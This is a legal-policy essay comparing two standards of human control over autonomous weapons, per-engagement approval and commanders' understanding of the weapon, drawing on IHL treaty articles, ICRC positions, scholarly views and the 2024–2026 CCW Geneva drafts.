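# Human control of autonomous weapons as a legal standard: commanders' understanding, training and design compared with approval of each attack

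## Weapons that choose their targets and two ways to require human control

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. To engage a target is to apply force to it once, for example by firing a gun at it or flying an armed drone into it. People still build the weapon, decide to use it and switch it on, but the weapon itself finds and strikes a particular object that fits a description.

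International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether the law needs additions. Few governments dispute that people should stay in control, but they disagree about what control consists of. One view is that a person must approve each strike. Another is that the people who use the weapon must understand it well enough to know what it will do, and that its design, its testing and their training must make that understanding possible.

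### From sensor to strike

A landmine is about the simplest autonomous weapon, at least under the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). After a soldier lays and arms the mine, anyone or anything that puts enough weight in the right place sets it off.

More elaborate weapons go through the same steps. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, sound or radio emissions. The weapon compares these measurements with a target profile, a general description of the kind of object it should strike, such as the radar signature and speed of a certain type of missile. If the measurements match the profile, the weapon strikes. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do the matching but is not required. The person who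 activates the weapon therefore knows the target profile, but usually does not know which object will match it, or exactly where and when.

Weapons that choose their targets have been in service for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how the system searches, detects an object, evaluates whether it is a threat, tracks it, fires, and then assesses whether it destroyed the target. The system completes this cycle without operator input. Germany's MANTIS does a similar job on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

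Many air-defence systems have a mode in which the crew authorises each shot and an automatic mode in which the crew sets the conditions and the system fires at whatever meets them. The same battery can therefore switch between autonomous operation and direct human authorisation with no change to its hardware.

Loitering munitions increase the time and distance between the human decision and the attack. They are small aircraft that carry a warhead and circle over an area until they find something to attack. Israel's Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours and dive onto one without further human input. When a crew switches Phalanx to automatic, the object it fires at may be seconds away and heading for the ship, but a crew that launches a Harpy may not know whether there is a radar in the area at all, and the situation on the ground can change a good deal during the search.

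According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far typically used these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and a human operator who can step in supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the exception, and the harm they cause is well known. The Dutch peace organisation PAX explains in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that users can understand existing defensive systems fairly easily, partly because they are in the same place as the weapon and notice when the surroundings change. The target profile is also simple, a projectile in the sky, so the operator has a good idea of what might trigger the weapon. Newer systems weaken both conditions because they move around more, recognise more complicated targets and sometimes operate in swarms, so users now have to make a deliberate effort to understand them.

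### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend targets but apply no force themselves, so they are not autonomous weapons. Sari gives the example of Project Maven, a United States programme that uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Another is Israel's Habsora, which reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. A person makes at least one decision between the software's output and any strike. How much thought goes into that decision is a separate question, which arises wherever a person must approve what a machine proposes. A homing missile that an operator fires at a target already chosen is not an autonomous weapon either. The United States Department of Defense calls it semi-autonomous.

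States now have a shared working description of a "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS). The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted it on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of a report. The GGE drafted elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which 128 states discuss the subject by consensus. The report describes a LAWS as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the human who operates the system.

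According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that whether a weapon fits the characterisation depends on its capability, not its designers' purpose. An air-defence battery with an automatic mode would therefore seem to fit even when its crew approves every shot. The chair also said that a weapon still fits the characterisation if the attackers give it a class of targets and it picks individual objects within that class. The chair distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", which the attackers determine themselves, such as a particular formation.

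The wording leaves unclear which components count as part of a weapon system. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, Sari points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the components that "operate together" may differ from one strike to the next. Read literally, the text might cover a sensor merely because it could feed data to an autonomous weapon, and it is unclear whether states intended that.

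### The loop, and what it leaves out

Writers on human control often sort weapons by a person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding and striking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only after a person authorises the strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

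These labels are useful for describing how a weapon operates, but they don't indicate what the person knows, and they indicate little about what the person can change. A person is in the loop in both of the following examples. In the first, a fighter pilot has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about it comes from sensors and computers, and a computer will guide the missile. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre 2015) nevertheless treats this as a clear case of human control. In the second, a person presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, with no real awareness of what is going on. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016) does not consider this control in any substantive sense.

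The two acts are physically much the same. Any difference between them must come from what each person pressing the button knows about how the sensors work, when they give misleading readings, and what else might be in the area.

The other two labels have the same gap. A supervisor on the loop can do little about a gun that completes its cycle before anyone can react, but can do more about a munition that circles for an hour before it dives. A crew that sends a munition with a narrow target profile over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes is out of the loop, but it may have a better idea of what the munition will hit than an operator who approves forty targets in a shift.

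Sari describes target selection in NATO doctrine as a long process in which staff narrow a pool of candidates through successive political, operational and legal filters. An autonomous weapon takes over some of the steps near the end, after people have chosen the category of target, so "out of the loop" means only that people are absent from those final steps.

### Three rules that the user must apply

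Human control matters legally because IHL addresses its rules on targeting to people. Three of them recur throughout the debate.

The principle of distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, such as enemy tanks. A commuter bus is normally a civilian object, but it may become a military objective while it carries soldiers to the front. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

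Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Destroying one supply truck in a crowded market would normally break this rule, even though the truck is a lawful target.

Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A commander who wants to destroy a bridge and learns that a column of refugees is crossing it should wait, if feasible.

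All three are easiest to picture when a soldier aims at one particular truck and can ask whether it is military and who is standing near it. The user of an autonomous weapon has to ask the same questions about a target description, before anyone knows which truck will match it. An army's utility trucks may have the same shape as trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC concludes that users must assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period in which it is active, and must allow for foreseeable changes during that time. This assessment is demanding and requires users to know a lot about the weapon.

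### "Meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" came to stand for these concerns. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, first used it in a 2013 report on United Kingdom policy. By May 2014, when the CCW states held their first discussions of autonomous weapons, it had become a major theme. Its vagueness helped it gain support, since governments that agreed on little else could all endorse it. Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, warned that without a definition it risked becoming a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. Roff and Moyes, who wrote their paper under a grant to Arizona State University in partnership with Article 36, more or less conceded the point, since they took the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to settle what the phrase requires.

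Horowitz and Scharre found that people used the phrase "meaningful human control" in two ways. Some took it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that their users can comply with existing law. Others took it as a new and separate requirement, under which a weapon without meaningful human control should be illegal even if someone could use it in full compliance with every existing rule.

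Article 36 asked for control "over individual attacks", which can be read in more than one way. An attack is the legal unit to which the targeting rules apply, and on some readings a single attack may contain several engagements. A commander might then control an attack by setting its terms at the outset, without approving each strike. The ICRC argues that every engagement is a separate attack, so control over individual attacks would mean control over individual strikes. But the ICRC also holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so its reading does not settle whether someone must approve each strike at the last moment. The Geneva drafts of 2024 to 2026 use a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which the required degree of control varies with the circumstances.

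### The two standards side by side

Per-engagement approval requires a person to authorise each engagement before it happens. A weapon used under this rule is not operating autonomously, even if it is capable of doing so. Applying the rule to all weapons would in effect ban autonomous use.

The second approach has no settled name in any treaty, but it can be called an "understanding standard". It requires those who use a weapon to know its capabilities, limits and likely effects well enough to apply the law, and it requires design, testing and training that make this possible. An early version appears in Horowitz and Scharre's definition of meaningful human control. Under that definition, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully, and the weapon's design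 and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control. The definition does not require a person to approve each target.

| | Per-engagement approval | Understanding standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The operator or commander who supervises the weapon | Designers, testers, legal reviewers and trainers, as well as the commander and operators |
| What they must do | Examine the proposed target and authorise or refuse that one use of force | Find out what the weapon does and where it fails, pass this on to its users, and set limits on targets, area and duration that keep its strikes lawful |
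| When | After the weapon has found a target and before it fires, every time | Mostly before activation, and again when the weapon or the circumstances change |
| What an outsider could check | A time-stamped record of approval for each strike, what the screen displayed, and how long the operator had | Test results, the legal review, training records, the orders for the mission, and whether the commander's expectations had a sound basis |

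Suppose a commander wants to send a loitering munition along a coast for three hours to destroy enemy air-defence radars. Under per-engagement approval, the munition needs a working communications link. When it detects a radar, an operator sees the location and whatever else the sensors provide, and decides whether to let it attack. If it turns out to have hit a civilian harbour radar, an investigator can begin by asking whether someone approved the strike and what was on the screen at the time.

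Under the understanding standard, most of the work comes before launch. The commander has to know which emissions the munition reacts to, whether a harbour radar or a merchant ship could produce a similar signal, what the munition does if the target radar shuts down during the dive, and how the enemy might deceive it. If the answers are poor, the commander narrows the area, shortens the mission or does not launch the munition. An investigator also has more questions to ask: what the commander knew and on what evidence, whether anyone had tested the munition near civilian radars, and whether the limits on the mission fit the test results.

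Approval is much easier to verify than understanding, since it only requires checking a log for an entry for the strike. But that entry proves only that somebody pressed the button, and Roff and Moyes's objection fully applies to it. Evidence of understanding bears more directly on what IHL requires of an attacker, but it is spread across years of work by different organisations, and much of it is likely to be secret.

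A rule can also combine the two. It could require understanding of every autonomous weapon, plus approval of each attack wherever civilians are likely to be present, or it could make approval the default and exempt listed systems such as anti-missile guns. The ICRC's proposal lies somewhere in between. It would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, it would limit the targets, duration and area of use, and require human supervision with the ability to intervene in time and switch the weapon off. A supervisor could stop a strike but would not have to approve it beforehand. In practice, approval also depends on some understanding, because an operator who does not know what makes the system mark a truck as hostile has little basis for refusing.

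## What existing law requires a commander to know

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main written rules on targeting, has no article obliging commanders to understand a weapon before they use it. Lawyers who believe commanders have this obligation derive it from articles drafted with artillery and bombers in mind. These articles give people tasks that they cannot do properly without knowing how a weapon will behave. The argument is good, but it supports a narrower duty than the phrase "duty to understand" suggests, and it leaves open whether a person must also control each strike.

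### Article 57: verifying, choosing and calling off

Most of the duties in Article 57, on precautions in attack, fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", in practice commanders and their staffs. Activation is the last point at which they can be sure of making a decision about an autonomous weapon, so they need the relevant knowledge by then. The article mentions no particular technology, so the entries in the right-hand column below are inferences from each duty.

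| Duty in Article 57 | What the person must know about an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military: 2(a)(i) | Which objects fit the target profile, which civilian objects resemble them, and how close a match must be before the weapon strikes |
| Take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods: 2(a)(ii) | How its likely errors and effects compare with those of the other weapons available |
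| Refrain from an attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm: 2(a)(iii) | How many strikes it may make, where they may fall, and what each does to the surroundings |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military, or the harm excessive: 2(b) | What it reports back, whether a recall order will reach it, and what it does if the link fails |
| Warn civilians effectively, unless circumstances do not permit: 2(c) | Roughly where and when it may strike |

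The CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The ICRC gives the word the same meaning in Article 57. This definition requires less of a company commander under fire, who cannot check as much as a staff with two weeks to plan. That allowance matters less for knowledge of one's own weapon, because an army can acquire most of that knowledge before the fighting starts. The word "feasible" also does not appear in the treaty's rules on expected excessive harm, cancelling attacks or giving warnings, though the rule on warnings has its own exception for circumstances that do not permit one.

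The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from taking a precaution. If a crew could have used a missile whose operator would have seen a bus in time to call off the strike, the rules may require the missile. A technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions, because the commander still has to find out whether the feature will protect anyone in the particular attack.

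The Protocol requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt, and it sets a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians. An autonomous weapon handles doubt with a threshold, striking only when a person or object resembles a target closely enough. Commanders who don't know where the engineers set that threshold cannot tell how the weapon treats doubtful cases.

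The duty to cancel is the hardest to apply to autonomous weapons. The ICRC reasons that instructions given before an attack are not enough on their own, since the duty continues after launch. It therefore proposes that users be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, and that where they cannot, designers must build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Horowitz and Scharre answered demands of this kind by arguing that nobody can call back a thrown rock either, and the law has never treated projectiles as unlawful for that reason. This comparison becomes weaker the longer a weapon stays active. A shell is in the air for a minute or so, and little new is likely to become apparent in that time, but a munition may circle for hours while a convoy of refugees enters the area.

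### Article 51(4): weapons that nobody can aim

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks and lists three kinds: those not directed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, and those using a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

The ICRC applies this article to what users know as well as to the weapons themselves. In its view, a person carries out an indiscriminate attack if they activate an autonomous weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. The ICRC likens this to "blind firing". Users must know what the sensors measure, how the target profile defines a target, and what effects to expect in the circumstances. They must also allow for error, malfunction, tampering and enemy deception.

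The wording of the article does not fit this conclusion perfectly. The clauses on weapons that nobody can direct, or whose effects nobody can limit, concern what the weapon can do, whatever its user knows. Those two clauses seem not to apply if an officer who has read nothing about a munition uses one that really does strike only tanks, because a better-informed officer could direct it and limit its effects. The clause on attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific objective fits better, because directing a weapon requires some grounds for thinking it will go where one intends. Even so, Article 57 is the more natural basis for saying that the uninformed officer broke the law.

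The Geneva negotiators' draft of July 2026 addressed this gap by adding the word "anticipate". It prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) presents that provision as reflecting the existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. However, Article 51(4) does not contain the word "anticipated", so the draft at least makes explicit a requirement that readers of the Protocol have to infer.

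The ICRC argues that some weapons are indiscriminate by nature because no user could understand them well enough. It is particularly worried about machine-learning systems whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, and about complex swarms whose behaviour people can predict only as a distribution of probabilities. The worry about learning systems is well founded, since test results no longer describe the weapon after such a change. The argument about swarms is weaker, because probabilistic behaviour is not enough to make a weapon indiscriminate. A howitzer also scatters its shells around the aiming point, and the crew knows only how wide the scatter is likely to be. A swarm would be unlawful to use if nobody knew its distribution, or if the distribution were too wide to keep strikes away from civilians.

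### Articles 82, 83 and 87: advice, instruction and command

Article 82 requires states to have legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders on applying the treaty. A lawyer can give little useful advice about a loitering munition without knowing what triggers it. Somebody therefore has to explain the test reports in terms a lawyer can use, but the article does not assign that job to anyone.

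Article 83 requires states to include the law in their programmes of military instruction. It also requires military and civilian authorities responsible for applying the Protocol in wartime to be "fully acquainted with the text thereof". This is the Protocol's most explicit requirement of knowledge, and it concerns the treaty's text. The drafters included no similar requirement about weapons, which counts against reading an independent duty to understand weapons into the rest of the Protocol.

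Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their command. Commanders must ensure, in keeping with their level of responsibility, that those people know their obligations, and must step in when they learn that subordinates are about to commit a breach. If a crew proposes to send munitions against army trucks near a road full of refugees, the commander will recognise this as a likely breach only if they know that the munition cannot tell army trucks from other trucks. Because the article covers "persons" under the commander's control, the munition itself does not count as a subordinate, but commanders are responsible for how their people use it.

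### States outside the treaty

The United States, Türkiye, Israel and India are not parties to the Protocol, but custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law, can still bind them. One reason the ICRC (1995) gave for identifying customary rules was that a treaty may not cover a conflict if the state concerned never joined it. The ICRC published its list of customary rules ten years later. Its position paper on autonomous weapons pairs the duties in Articles 51 and 57 with rules from that list on indiscriminate attacks, proportionality, verification, choice of means, warnings and cancellation. The list also includes rules on legal advisers and instruction in the law.

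On this view an American or Turkish commander needs to know much the same things as a German one. But the customary rule on cancelling attacks requires parties to do everything *feasible* to cancel, which is less strict than the treaty's wording and more permissive of weapons that nobody can recall. The list of customary rules is also the ICRC's own work, whose methods United States government lawyers criticised in 2006. The United States nevertheless told the United Nations in 2024 that IHL already provides the prohibitions and regulations that apply to autonomous weapons.

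### From foreseeing effects to understanding the weapon

The argument that connects these articles to understanding has five steps:

1. The law gives certain judgements to the people who plan or decide on an attack: whether the targets are military, how much civilian harm to expect, and whether to go ahead.
2. These judgements concern what will happen after the decision.
3. What an autonomous weapon does after the decision depends partly on how it responds to the things its sensors detect.
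4. People who cannot foresee that response cannot make the judgements.
5. People who cannot make the judgements may not launch the attack.

Some scholars dispute the assumption that people must make all these judgements themselves. Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, argued in 2020 that IHL does not require direct human control over weapons. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, likewise accept that machines might come to distinguish civilians from combatants, or even weigh proportionality, more accurately than people do. (Both are Israeli law professors, and they go on to argue against autonomous weapons on other grounds.)

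The need for commanders to understand a weapon would largely remain even if it could weigh civilian harm better than any officer. Somebody would still decide to launch it, and Article 57 would apply to that person. To launch it lawfully, they would need good grounds for believing that it weighs harm well in that particular town and against that particular enemy. They could get those grounds only by knowing how the weapon performs and where it fails.

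Commanders may have a separate duty to understand their weapons, or they may need that understanding only to meet duties that everyone already accepts. In many cases the distinction makes no difference. An officer who sends an unfamiliar munition over a town has broken the law on either reading, even if by luck it hits only tanks, because the officer did not do everything feasible to verify the targets, as Article 57 requires.

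The readings lead to different results in other cases. Suppose an officer who knows equally little launches the munition into a desert valley where reconnaissance has found an enemy tank battalion and nothing else. If understanding the weapon is a separate duty, the officer broke it. If understanding is only a condition, the officer probably did nothing wrong, provided that the munition will stay in the valley, because the facts about the valley are enough to settle the legal questions. Or suppose an army buys the munition, trains nobody and never uses it. That army would be in breach of a separate duty even in peacetime, but not of Article 57, because there has been no attack. The state may still have failed to review the weapon properly.

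The existing text is better read as making a commander's understanding of a weapon a condition for meeting other obligations than as creating a separate duty to understand it. No sentence in the Protocol creates that duty, and the obligations it does contain cover almost every case in which ignorance is dangerous. Poor training records therefore do not prove a violation by themselves. Someone judging compliance has to identify an attack, and then a precaution or judgement that the commander could not carry out because they did not understand the weapon. A rule that governed training and design directly would have to come from new law or from a state's own regulations.

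### How much knowledge is enough

Lawyers usually judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done in the same position with the same information. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a version of this test in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled Sarajevo. The tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in his circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

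Under this test, commanders are not liable for honest mistakes about the enemy. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, wantonly devastating northern Norway during the retreat of 1944. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the judges assessed his decision by how the situation appeared to him at the time.

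A commander who misjudges an autonomous weapon will find it harder than Rendulic did to defend the mistake by pointing to what he knew at the time. Rendulic could not ask the Soviet army for its plans, but commanders can ask their own army what a munition's sensor responds to. They need not know all of this themselves. They can rely on staff officers, manuals and test reports unless they have reason to doubt them, for example because the same type of munition attacked a tractor the week before.

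Comparing a commander with other officers is a weaker test when the weapon is new. There may be no experienced users to compare the commander with, and if armies generally train their officers badly, an officer who knows very little will look normal. A tribunal would do better to ask what a careful officer would have found out than what officers usually know.

If autonomous weapons are held to the same standard as artillery, a commander should need to know how the weapon behaves but not how its software works. Few artillery commanders could explain the chemistry of the propellant, and nobody thinks this makes their fire unlawful. They know from firing tables how far a shell flies, how widely shells scatter and how wind affects them.

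Guided munitions require slightly deeper knowledge. The ICRC says users must know whether a munition steers by satellite signal or by laser, because false signals can mislead satellite guidance and smoke can block a laser. Users need to understand the guidance well enough to tell when it will stop working, but not well enough to build it. The ICRC asks the same of those who use autonomous weapons. They should know, for example, whether darkness, weather or jamming affects how the sensors and algorithms measure things.

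The comparison with artillery is limited because the two weapons fail in different ways. A shell that misses usually lands near the gunner's chosen point, so the commander can draw a circle on the map and check who is inside it. An autonomous munition that misidentifies a lorry as a tank hits the lorry accurately, wherever it is in the search area. The commander therefore needs to know which other objects the sensor could misidentify as tanks, and how many of them are in that area.

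Test results alone are not enough, because the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing also depends on what is in the target area. Suppose a type of munition attacks 90 per cent of the tanks that its sensors detect and 1 per cent of the lorries. Over a desert with ten tanks and ten lorries, a large salvo should hit about nine tanks and most likely no lorries. Over a road with ten tanks and 900 lorries, the same salvo should hit about nine tanks and nine lorries, so half of its strikes would hit the wrong thing even though the munition is just as reliable there.

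The 1 per cent figure also holds only for lorries like those in the tests. A commander who knows that the sensor identifies targets by heat and outline can foresee that it may misidentify a lorry carrying a long steel pipe, even if nobody tested one. So existing law seems to require a commander to know how the weapon behaves in stated conditions, how closely the mission matches those conditions, and enough about the mechanism to notice when they don't match. It does not seem to require an engineer's knowledge of the weapon's internal workings.

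The ICRC says users must be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. Articles 51 and 57 readily support the requirement to predict but offer weaker support for the requirement to explain. Both articles concern the decision to attack, and a commander can reliably foresee what a weapon will do without being able to say why. The requirement to explain makes more sense for legal reviewers before the weapon enters service and for investigators after something has gone wrong.

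### Whether the law already requires human control

The ICRC holds that existing law requires human judgement specific to the circumstances of an attack. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether the attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision. On the ICRC's reading, they make this judgement before activating the weapon and need not approve each engagement. Strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings make such a judgement possible. The ICRC acknowledges that states differ over which limits follow from existing rules and that those rules do not answer every question, so it wants a treaty.

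The United States denies that IHL requires human control. At a Geneva session in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, American delegates called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a new term, not an IHL requirement. Russia objected that the phrase is subjective and has no general relation to international law. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the American delegation again declined to accept fixed thresholds in March 2026.

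In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States instead treats the key issue as whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. According to the paper, states should reduce the risk of unintended engagements and enable personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A machine can carry out a commander's intention without the commander knowing each target. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) list, among the ways of using autonomy, selecting specific targets that the commander did not know of when the weapon was activated.

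The American position fits an understanding standard better than it fits approval of each engagement, because commanders cannot tell whether a weapon will carry out their intentions unless they know what it will do. It is also sound up to a point as a reading of the treaty, since no article mentions control of weapons. Its weakness is the word "appropriate", which lets the commander's own government decide how much judgement is enough. The commander's intention must also be lawful. A weapon that strikes every truck on a road, as its commander intended, may still be hitting civilians.

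Shany and Shereshevsky want new law. They define meaningful human control narrowly, as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. They think this control would matter even if machines obeyed IHL better than soldiers, because IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires them to. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier who ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers, but chose not to. They argue that an autonomous weapon removes both the soldier's chance to refrain and the target's hope of being spared.

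Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit rule in IHL that requires this kind of human control. One could appeal to the Martens clause, an old treaty provision that refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies, but they doubt that states would accept the result. In 2009 the ICRC derived a duty to use the least harmful means, even against lawful targets, from the principles of humanity and military necessity, and important states and commentators largely rejected it. Shany and Shereshevsky also warn that if lawyers interpret the principle of humanity too broadly, others may do the same with military necessity, for example to justify attacks on an armed group's finances.

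Shany and Shereshevsky see a stronger legal basis for their objection in human rights law, above all in the right to life. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said that states should not put autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement into operation until it is established that their use conforms with that right. Because international humanitarian law (IHL) does not address the dignity of people targeted by a machine, Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law can fill the gap even on the battlefield. They concede that states may not agree, and that a great reduction in suffering might outweigh their objection. They would prefer a set of IHL rules written for the purpose.

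However well a commander understands a munition, nobody will be there to spare the person it is about to kill. The possibility of mercy is therefore one of the better arguments for keeping a person in or on the loop when the targets are people, though it has little force for a gun that shoots down missiles. It also requires little of the person in the loop. Shany and Shereshevsky hold that the formal ability to refuse is what matters, so soldiers who habitually defer to a computer's recommendation still exercise choice. An operator could meet that requirement while knowing almost nothing about the weapon.

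### Whether a vague standard is an advantage

If states write a new rule, they have to decide how precise to make it. Rebecca Crootof's *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) defends leaving that phrase partly undefined. She observes that one state might take it to require approval of each action, another a human veto, and a third nothing beyond the original programming. She argues that international law often develops from such loose agreement. For example, states first agree that everyone has a right to life, and later argue about what this means for capital punishment. States can also apply a flexible term to technology that its drafters did not foresee.

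She points to two established rules that work like this, the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both are clear in extreme cases but leave room for honest disagreement about the cases in between.

Crootof argues that existing targeting law should be the minimum standard, so that nobody may interpret human control in a way that weakens distinction, proportionality or precautions. She criticises the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, for a definition that requires full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. If applied to every weapon, this definition would rule out many precision-guided munitions. A commander might then have to send a piloted bomber instead, which would put the crew and civilians in more danger.

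One objection is that a vague standard lets each state judge itself. Several states had already complained in Geneva in 2015 that the concept was too vague and subjective. No international body checks a government's claim that its control is meaningful, and a government that wants a weapon has an incentive to make that claim. One of Crootof's examples supports this objection. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already unlawful as indiscriminate weapons, and the United States answered that self-deactivating mines were not. The general rule did not settle the dispute, and the states that wanted to eliminate the mines wrote a specific ban in 1997, which bound only the states that joined.

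Human Rights Watch (2025) makes a related objection to standards that vary with context. It argues that the level of human judgement and control should determine whether it is acceptable to use the weapon in a given context, "not the other way around". Otherwise a government could cite a fast and confusing battle to justify requiring less control, when those conditions may be a reason not to use the weapon.

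Crootof quotes Horowitz and Scharre's definition as an attempt at clarity, but notes that states would still argue about what counts as "informed" decisions, "sufficient" information and "proper" training. An understanding standard has the same problem, but Crootof's floor, which includes the duties in Articles 51 and 57, makes it easier to manage. Those duties replace a general argument about sufficient information with questions about one attack, such as whether the commander knew that the munition could mistake a lorry for a tank and had checked for lorries on the road.

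## What states have agreed and disputed in the Geneva talks

A rule that governs training and design directly would have to be new law, and governments have tried to write one in the CCW. Because the CCW works by consensus, any party can block a text. The parties asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate reproduced in United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore propose what a treaty might contain, but could not decide that there would be one.

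Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group through 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Wording and paragraph numbers changed repeatedly in the last week, before the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The adopted document, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is therefore the right one to use when applying the report, rather than the drafts of 7 July and 3 September that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists beside it.

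Most of the public record of that week consists of web transcripts, which the UN produces with speech-recognition software. They are not official records and contain errors. For example, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the adoption, the chair appears to report a requirement of "controlling human judgment". He almost certainly said "control and human judgment".

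### From "interaction" to "judgement and control"

The CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, none of which requires human control of a weapon. The closest one uses a looser term, "human-machine interaction". This interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and it should ensure that any use complies with international law. The amount needed depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The word "control" appears only in a principle on accountability, in the phrase "chain of human command and control".

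In its 2023 report, the group concluded that control over these weapons is needed to comply with the law, but did not specify that the control should be human. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group also agreed that states must ensure they meet their legal obligations throughout a weapon's life cycle. Where necessary, they should limit its targets, duration and area of operation, and train its operators.

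In den Bosch then introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised between rounds of talks. Under Box III of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. Under the same box, states should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and ensure that those responsible for their use can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapons should not be able to change their mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and either users should be able to deactivate them in time or they should disable themselves.

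Under Box IV, which covers preparation, states should test a weapon, including in realistic simulations, and give guidance, training and instructions to its operators and the chain of command, to ensure that its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". Box V adds interfaces that people can understand, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected circumstances.

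Together, the three boxes come close to a full statement of the understanding standard. Article 36, the organisation that coined "meaningful human control", saw the draft in roughly this way in 2025. Reaching Critical Will reported that Article 36 called such phrases an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific rules behind it, on control of the context and on understanding the weapon. On this view, the list of measures matters more than the phrase above it, although delegations later spent much of their last week on the phrase.

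### "Must" and "should"

The verbs in the December text show how much of this states were prepared to treat as an obligation.

| Wording | What it governed in the text of 18 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| "It is prohibited" | Using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use; using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires; attacking civilians with autonomous weapons |
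| "shall" | Refraining from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully |
| "must" | Taking the prohibitions and measures into account in design, development and use; ensuring individual accountability; preventing and suppressing violations; having effective ways to investigate incidents |
| "is needed" | Context-appropriate human judgement and control |
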